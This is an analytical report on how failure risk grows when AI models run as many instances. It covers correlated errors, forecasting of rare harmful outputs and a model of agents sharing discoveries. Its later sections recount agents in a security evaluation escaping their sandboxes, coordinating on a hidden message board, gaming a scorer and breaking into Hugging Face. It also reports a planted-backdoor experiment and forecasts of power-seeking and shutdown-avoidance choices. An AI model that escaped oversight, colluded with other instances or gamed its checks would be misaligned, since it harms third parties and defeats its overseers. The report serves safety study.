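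On the GAIA question set, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o at the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 at the easiest. GPT-5, the more accurate of the two, had the higher correlation at all three levels. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from documents, correlations across models ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the figures count all wrong answers, most of which are harmless. They also depend on the mix of questions, because a test with both very easy and very hard questions produces more agreement. Still, the lowest value is three times the ρ of 0.1 in the example.

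Two instances can both fail and still give different wrong answers, which may partly cancel out. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. The main test used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly, with the same weights in both modes. Each version answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times.

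| Test, smaller Qwen3 model | Wrong answers that coincide, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mathematics problems, open-ended | 51% | 38% |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 77% | 65% |

If the model picked at random among the three wrong options on the science test, two wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Reasoning raised the rate at which wrong answers matched in all ten comparisons of model size and benchmark. It also made the model more accurate. The share of problems it got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. In the formula, p falls, so expected harm falls too, but the remaining errors are more alike, and some are identical every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples are all the same wrong answer. Asking another copy of the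 model can't reveal such an error.

### Whether different models help

One remedy for copies of a model failing together is to use several models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup is useful when a model stops working, because the failure is obvious, but less useful when the model gives plausible wrong answers, because nothing prompts the developer to switch.

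The benefit also depends on how independently the other models fail. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. In a million further test cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. They drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them, which is not always the same circle.

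Changing the agent system made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the worst combinations failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't remove an error that two of the three programs share. The experiment covers only one specification. It also includes only one program for each combination of system, model and language, so it doesn't measure how copies of a single model differ.

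Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how well a compression program could shorten one model's responses after processing another's, since it can shorten them more when the two share patterns. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that the measure reflected similarity in how the models order their text. Then they tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks and measured how much more often than chance each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer.

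Pairs of models that differed more in this way shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost none of the shared error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore halve the shared error above chance, but would not eliminate it. The study is observational, and the researchers did not test whether systems built from dissimilar models fail less often.

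Ross and colleagues examined correlation between models in simulated financial trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, averaged five responses per scenario, and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour did not correct the price. When it is averaged across many models, its variance follows the same formula as the variance of the share of failing instances, with the variance of one model's behaviour in place of p(1 − p). Adding more models therefore cannot reduce the variance below a minimum, which they call an *aggregation floor*. They estimated this floor at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for one model, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. Averaging five responses removes some random variation, so the correlation between single trades is probably lower.

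The more capable two models were, the more their remaining behaviour agreed. Capability explained much of the difference between pairs, but sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlation. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and, judging by the paper's list, only about three pairs shared a provider. They also cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found about 60% agreement on incorrect answers and attributed it to shared architectures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not settle on a cause, but it also says that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. It calls widely used models "single points of failure" because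 a few of them now support applications across healthcare, finance and education.

### When shared behaviour is right and when it is wrong

A second set of experiments by Ross and colleagues is closer to the case of many instances, because all the AI traders in each market ran the same model, while the other traders traded at random. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. When the AI traders received an accurate estimate of the true value, the market price followed that value more closely as their share of the market grew. Correlation is an advantage when every instance makes the same correct decision.

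The result reversed when the researchers added eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The average gap between price and true value in an all-AI market was then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of trades that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42%, worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

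This is evidence that one shared source of bad information can turn a whole population of instances from helpful to harmful. However, the comments also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether models follow instructions in their input. Each condition had only three runs, in a market with a single asset. The experiment varied the share of AI traders but not the total number, so it does not test whether the floor remains as N grows.

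### Different inputs, local corrections and shared repairs

Most instances in a public service work on different tasks for different people, so ρ is well below the values measured by running the same question repeatedly. Suppose a news event leads users to ask 10% of a million instances the same new question while the others do unrelated work. If two runs on that question have a correlation of 0.7, the average correlation across all pairs is 0.7 × 10% × 10%, or 0.007. At p = 1%, the standard deviation is then about 0.8 percentage points, which is roughly a quarter of the value for ρ = 0.1 but still more than 80 times the value for independent instances. The evidence therefore supports expecting a low ρ when instances do different tasks, but even a low ρ matters with a million instances.

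Users also correct some errors before they do harm. If users caught half of all failures at random, both the average share of harmful failures and its standard deviation would halve. Bad periods would be half as severe, but they would still exceed the average by the same proportion. There is only weak evidence that users catch this many. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Security flaws are unusually hard to see, and users are presumably better at spotting a wrong address or a broken link. But when a wrong answer looks right, many users may accept it for the same reason. Ghanem also cites research in which people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form their own judgement before seeing it.

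A shared fault should be easier to reproduce. If a particular request triggers it in 90% of runs, an engineer who has the request will probably see the fault on the first attempt. If the fault appears in only one run in a thousand, the engineer needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. The high correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured suggest that many failures recur on the same input, and every outcome in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recurred in the repeated runs. This evidence is indirect, because neither study timed engineers tracing a fault in a live service. The engineer also has to know which request to try, which depends on the reports that reach the developer.

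The best-supported reply is that one repair can reach every instance. A developer can reach every new conversation by editing one system prompt, while a company that wants 10,000 employees to change a habit has to train them all, and some will forget. The single edit shortens the response lag and so lowers expected harm, whatever the value of ρ. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counts rapid patching as an underappreciated protection, partly because companies rebuild much of their AI software every few months. Those rebuilds remove old faults but are far too slow to end a harm that builds up over three days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that fixing a deployed model is difficult because changes disrupt the operations that depend on it, and that existing measures have limited effect. A faulty repair also reaches every instance, so an edit that stops one harmful behavior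 can introduce another in a million instances.

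## Rare failures that appear only at large scale

An engineer can quickly reproduce a shared fault once someone has found the request that triggers it. But some faults are so rare that no request in the developer's tests triggers them. They first appear after release, among billions of responses, when users are already exposed.

If each response fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

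1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of failures is n × p. The table uses a failure rate of one in 10 million.

| Responses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |

A model that fails about once in 10 million responses would show no failures in 999 of every 1,000 tests of 10,000 responses, but it would produce about 100 failures in a billion responses. If failures cluster, as they tend to when instances share a model, a test is even less likely to include a failure at the same average rate.

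Such a rare failure matters only if it does a lot of harm. At this rate, the chat service with 3 billion responses a day would have 300 failures a day. If each failure cost $20, the total would be $6,000 a day, which is trivial compared with the service's daily value to its users of $30 million. If each cost $1 million, the total would be $300 million a day, ten times that value. The test of 10,000 responses would probably find no failures in either case, so the developer could not use it to distinguish the two cases before release.

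### What a clean test rules out

A clean test still puts a limit on the failure rate. Suppose that m test responses contain no failure (m no longer stands for Christiano's latency). The highest rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

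p ≈ 3 ÷ m

By the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no failures in 10,000 responses can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For the chat service, a rate just under that limit would mean about 900,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

It takes 30 million responses without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10 million. It takes 9 billion, or three days of the chat service's entire traffic, to show that the service will average less than one failure a day. To show that any deployment will average less than one failure, the test has to be three times as large as the deployment. The rule assumes that the test responses are independent. Running 100 prompts 100 times each gives much weaker evidence than running 10,000 different prompts, because copies of one model tend to respond the same way to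 the same prompt.

Tests of this size are rarely practical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The alternative is to learn more from each test query than whether one response was harmful.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a deployment from a much smaller test in which none had occurred. Their method has four steps.

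The first is to measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to that query shows the harmful behaviour. Two queries can both get a harmless first response even if one gets a harmful response once in a million attempts and the other once in 50. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with the normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which gave the fewest harmful answers, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

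The second step is to focus on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because they often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each fail once in a million attempts and one query fails once in 100. If users send each query once, the expected number of failures is about 0.011, and the query that fails once in 100 accounts for 91% of it. The quantity to forecast is therefore the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest probability in a deployment of n queries.

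The third step fits a line to the worst test queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

On this scale, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line:

ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how models improve during training. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, these ten range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

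The last step is to extend the line and set the share to 1/n, which gives the score that one query in n should exceed. Reversing the conversion turns that score back into an elicitation probability. If, in a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries cuts the remaining exponent by a third.

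| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for dangerous information on 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic, and the researchers divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They compared their method with a simpler *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary requests largely determine its prediction about extreme ones.

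The forecast for the worst query was within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal forecast. If these figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points.

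A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. It sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted a response as a success if it contained a key piece of the information. In some cases, a deployment query succeeded more than half the time even though no test query had. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power. The queries in this test were 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option would let it gain power, avoid being shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. Their forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal forecast, and it was too low in 24% of cases. Its error rose to 14 points when no tested prompt had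 made the misaligned option more likely than the other, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers averaged each prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

This experiment applies the scale argument to products as well as conversations. Each company that builds on a model writes its own system prompt, so a popular model runs under many more prompts than its developer can test. The worst of these prompts may produce behaviour that never appeared in testing.

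### Worse cases as well as more of them

The formula for H treats every action as equally likely to fail, so a larger deployment has more failures. According to the forecasts, its worst query is also more likely to fail. In the hypothetical table, the worst of 1,000 queries fails once in 10,000 attempts, while the worst of a million fails about once in 15. Anyone who sends that query again runs the same risk. In the experiments, the chance of at least one harmful response was sometimes high even when no single query was likely to elicit one.

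An elicitation probability measures how reliably a query causes harm but not how severe the harm is, and the worst harm can also grow with scale. The chat service in the original example has 3,000 harmful responses a day, which do $20 of harm on average. Suppose one in 1,000 of these does $10,000 of harm and the others do about $10. The service then has three $10,000 cases a day, while a service with a hundredth of the traffic has 30 harmful responses a day and a $10,000 case about once a month. The average harm, h, is $20 in both services, but a developer who estimated it from 30 failures in a trial would have a 97% chance of seeing no $10,000 case and so estimating h at about $10, half its true value.

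### Where the forecasts fail

Jones and colleagues assume that each kind of query makes up the same share of queries in testing as in deployment. Users may break this assumption by finding new uses for a model, and attackers may break it by changing their requests after a refusal.

Even when the assumption holds, the forecast can fail. Suppose one query in 100,000 is an unusual kind that fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of containing one, while a deployment of a million contains about ten. Without one in the test, the ten highest scores all come from common kinds of query, and the line through them doesn't account for the unusual kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The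 forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the other 2,050.

They also found that a line fitted to ten points tends to be too steep, which pushes forecasts upwards. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates than overestimates. This upward bias isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size varies with the test and the model, and an unusual kind of query can easily outweigh it.

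Small differences in wording can produce such a query. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one question raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. A test with one wording per question would have missed this, but a large population of users will try many wordings.

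The experiments also covered a limited range of scales. The largest simulated deployment was 900 times the size of the smallest test in the worst-query forecasts, and 5,000 times the size in the forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response. Forecasting one day of the chat service from 1,000 test queries requires extrapolating by a factor of 3 million. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Schwarzer and Niekum's results suggest that this is optimistic, because every tenfold increase can bring in kinds of query that were absent from the test.

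The experiments also cover only single responses, whereas an agent may take thousands of actions in one task. If each of 1,000 actions independently has a one-in-10-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of serious harm during the task is about one in 10,000. Measuring a task's elicitation probability requires running the whole task many times, and each run can take hours. An early action can also change the risk of every later one. Yet both cases that *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses to motivate research on rare behaviour involved agents. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, and agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks tried to hack government websites.

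Newer models have replaced the ones that Jones and colleagues tested, so the error rates they reported may not apply today. Schwarzer and Niekum saw no trend with model size, so their results give no reason to expect larger models to be easier to forecast.

### Newer methods for finding rare behaviour

*Importance sampling* can find rare failures with fewer samples by making them more common, then correcting the estimate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered model. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 10% divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000.

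This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments used small models that do not reason before answering. The reduction applies to rare answers to a known query, and the method does not help find unknown queries. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risk on unseen queries, but the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set and came from rewording the same questions.

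In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They repeatedly shift computing power towards unfinished responses that seem likelier to end in the rare behaviour. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling gives, but someone still has to find a way to judge which unfinished responses are getting closer to that behaviour.

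PosteriorBench tests whether such methods produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour, which developers need in order to recognise it later. Xun and colleagues used 20 real user prompts to generate a billion responses of at most 50 tokens from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. From these they built 21 tasks, with behaviours ranging in frequency from one response in ten to one in 100,000. They had collected true examples of each behaviour, so they could compare each method's examples with real ones.

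No method was both efficient and realistic. Instructing the model to produce the behaviour was efficient, but the results stopped improving much after about 100,000 model runs. Training on real examples caught up after about a million runs and kept improving, but collecting those examples requires the large-scale sampling that the method is supposed to replace. In one task, the model occasionally swore while explaining a slang phrase. When the researchers altered its internal activity to make it swear more, it produced mostly gibberish, from which a developer would learn little about the real failure. The methods did even worse on two behaviours in longer responses, although neither was especially rare.

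*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty for any system that must learn what leads to a rare event. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10 million appears, on average, once in every 10 million ordinary runs.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. Their main tests were synthetic, and the models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. These methods make small tests more informative, but none makes up for a large service being millions of times larger than a typical test. A limited first release is larger than most tests, but the rule of three applies to it too.

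Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, studies how the effort needed to make a model safe grows with the size of the model, not with the number of queries it answers, so his results do not narrow the gap either. In one analysis, the computing power needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. Canale makes no claim about today's most advanced models.

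In one experiment relevant to rare failures, he took models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only in response to a particular trigger. When training included the known trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour, but it survived training without the trigger at four of the five sizes.

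## When instances share what they discover

A rare failure normally affects only the conversation or task in which it occurs. But if instances can communicate, one can find an unusual method of exploitation and pass it on to the rest. In the formula H = n × p × h × T, the failure rate p is constant throughout the revision interval. When instances share such a method, p rises during the interval, because instances that would never have found the method themselves start using it.

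### A model of shared discovery

The following model is a simple illustration and does not come from a published study. N instances search independently, and each finds a given exploit at a rate of λ (lambda) per day, so an instance working alone takes 1 ÷ λ days on average. Every instance that has the exploit uses it until a correction arrives, T days after the instances start work. One instance using the exploit for one day counts as one *instance-day* of exploitation.

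Take 1,000 instances, one discovery per 1,000 instance-days of searching (λ = 0.001) and an interval of seven days. If the instances cannot communicate, about one of them finds the exploit each day, so seven have it by the end of the week. Each of the seven uses it for half the week on average, which makes 7 × 3.5, or about 25 instance-days. As long as only a small share of the instances find the exploit, the general formula is

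exploitation without sharing ≈ N × λ × T² ÷ 2

If the instances share what they find, the group needs only one discovery. It comes after 1 ÷ (N × λ) days on average, which is one day in this example, and all 1,000 instances then use the exploit for the remaining six days. That makes about 6,000 instance-days, nearly 250 times as many:

exploitation with sharing ≈ N × (T − 1 ÷ (N × λ))

This approximation works only if the group is almost certain to find the exploit before the correction. Small groups often don't find it in time, so the table uses the exact average for instances that share, N × T − (1 − e^(−NλT)) ÷ λ.

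| Instances | Instance-days without sharing | With sharing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 197 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 6,000 | 246 |
| 10,000 | 244 | 69,000 | 282 |

Without sharing, ten times as many instances always produce ten times as much exploitation. Sharing raises that factor to about 80 between 10 and 100 instances, because a larger group finds the exploit sooner and also has more members to use it. Between 1,000 and 10,000 instances, the factor is less than 12, because 1,000 instances already find the exploit early in the week and adding more saves little time.

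Communication also leaves people much less time to correct the instances. If people correct 1,000 communicating instances after one day instead of seven, about 370 instance-days of exploitation still occur. To limit the total to the isolated group's 25 instance-days, people would have to act within about five and a half hours.

The model assumes that sharing is instant and that every instance adopts the exploit. If news of the discovery takes a day to spread and only half the instances adopt it, the total falls from 6,000 to about 2,500, which is still a hundred times the figure without sharing. The model also assumes that instances search independently. Copies of one AI that tend to fail together may find the same exploit at about the same time anyway, so sharing adds less.

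Communication matters even more when an exploit requires several steps. Suppose it takes three discoveries in a fixed order, each made at a rate of one per 1,000 instance-days. If 1,000 isolated instances search for a week, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about one in 18,000. If they share each discovery, the group makes about one a day and has a 97% chance of completing all three within the week.

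### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far these assumptions hold in practice. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit, or attack, to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with each other. But they found a way to communicate, worked together on ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

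*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

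The agents' objective was incomplete. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, but Wijk and colleagues understand that the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, not how the agent had obtained it or what damage it had caused on the way.

Within an hour of the main board's creation, one agent proposed a general method for producing the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. Agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting those flags, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Much of the later activity on the board was aimed at fooling this check, which OpenAI had not built. The attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Contrary to the model's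 assumption, the early discovery therefore did not serve everyone. A mistaken belief spread along with it and led the group to a much more harmful project.

Sharing was fast but not instant. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. The number of agents using the board reached about 1,200 only after OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. There were tens of thousands of agents in all. If there were 20,000, about 6% of them ever used the board.

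Among the agents that did use it, adoption was close to the model's assumption. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the result and posted it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 on the board. Most of them were involved by about noon, and many stopped running at about 01:30 the next morning. If 480 agents took part for all 13.5 hours, they contributed about 270 instance-days, whereas a lone discoverer could have contributed only about half an instance-day.

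Adoption may have been high partly because cheating carried no extra penalty. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article from October 2026, describes an analysis of the grading by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its task would receive the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying another agent's exploit. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, even when they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical.

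### Ten weeks of warnings and corrections

Two months before the attack, the agents began leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages that many of them used. OpenAI gives the dates of the warnings and its own decisions in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | None |
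| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and sees forbidden internet access | No correction reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity puts the package store out of service | Investigation begins on 5 July |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have had administrator control of the store | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and blocks the routes the agents used |
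| 7 July | | Security evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new channel | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI makes contact the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | Another monitoring alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
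| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI blocks the evaluation and shuts down the agents' channels |

Agents communicated through the package store from 12 May until 20 July, with an interruption for the rebuild, so the revision interval was 69 days. The split between detection time and response lag depends on whose recognition counts. The responders on 27 June had already identified the message board. If that counts as recognition, detection took 46 days and the response took 23. However, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's existence or importance even during the early July repairs. If recognition came only on 19 July, detection took 68 days and the response took one.

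The more informative date is 27 June, although the second division makes OpenAI's response look much faster. By 27 June, people at the company had the main facts and the authority to stop the run, but they judged that stopping was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also describes the May observation and the June alert as warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

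On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and Hugging Face helped confirm the link the next day. No court has tested the allegations. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

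### Which corrections reached the cause

The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed the agents' administrator access and the old messages. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. But the evaluation still contained impossible tasks, the agents still shared one package store, and nobody had changed the models. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues studied. Within another 16 hours they were exchanging messages by a new method.

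Training helps explain how quickly this happened. The agents that set up the new channel ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available. In later reviews, OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of that model's training runs. It also found cases in which an agent went outside its permitted environment, completed its task and received a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely.

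Training can therefore act as a second, slower form of sharing. When one instance is rewarded for a successful method, the weights change, and every later instance is more likely to try something similar. In the model, this raises the discovery rate λ. Deleting the agents' messages does not undo this increase.

The table separates the effects of the main corrections from the problems that remained.

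| Correction | What it ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild of the package store, 5–6 July | The first board and a known route to the internet | Impossible tasks, a shared store and learned habits |
| Hugging Face's lockout, 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Agent activity inside OpenAI |
| Blocking of ExploitGym, 19–20 July | The runs that had produced the attack | Models with the same habits |
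| Shutdown of the research model and its relatives, 23–29 July | Use of those models | The training methods behind the habits |
| New training and monitoring, announced in August | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

The first four corrections dealt with particular routes, runs or models. Only the changes to training are aimed at the cause, since they are meant to penalise such behaviour as it develops and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. The order of the repairs reflects how OpenAI first interpreted the problem. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of later updates, that it initially treated the incident mainly as a security issue, but came to see the break-in as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Blocking a route is a reasonable response to a security flaw, but it does little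 to stop a model that will look for another route.

OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because people had already received one on 27 June and let the run continue. It may matter more that staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

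A later episode suggests that both the behaviour and the delay persist. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's account of a training run on 20 September, in which an agent escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the account is accurate, that delay is much shorter than the weeks that passed in May and June, but it is still long enough for communicating agents to spread a discovery, since more than 50 agents joined the July message board in its first three hours.

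### What numbers and specialisation added

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Agents specialised in parts of the work, and some coordinated the others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

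The board also let work outlast the agent that started it. About ten hours after the board began, its founder met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of findings. The new agent, which became the coordinator described above, could continue without repeating the research. An isolated agent's findings would have been lost to the others when its run ended.

Some agents went further and ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. An agent working only for its own score has little reason to do this, but in a group, one agent's failed run can inform hundreds of others. The model above leaves this out, because it gives each instance the same rate of discovery with or without communication. If communication leads agents to try riskier experiments, λ rises as well, and the figures for sharing are too low.

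The group also wasted much effort. The main coordinator complained in its reasoning about duplicated work, and conflicts sometimes broke out over shared tools. A few agents made most of the important discoveries, and one agent was behind two of the steps that led to the attack. This fits the basic model, in which having many searchers matters mainly because one of them is more likely to find something early. The group's dependence on a few agents was also a weakness. When many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face dropped considerably. The investigators think some outside process probably ended those runs, but don't know what it was.

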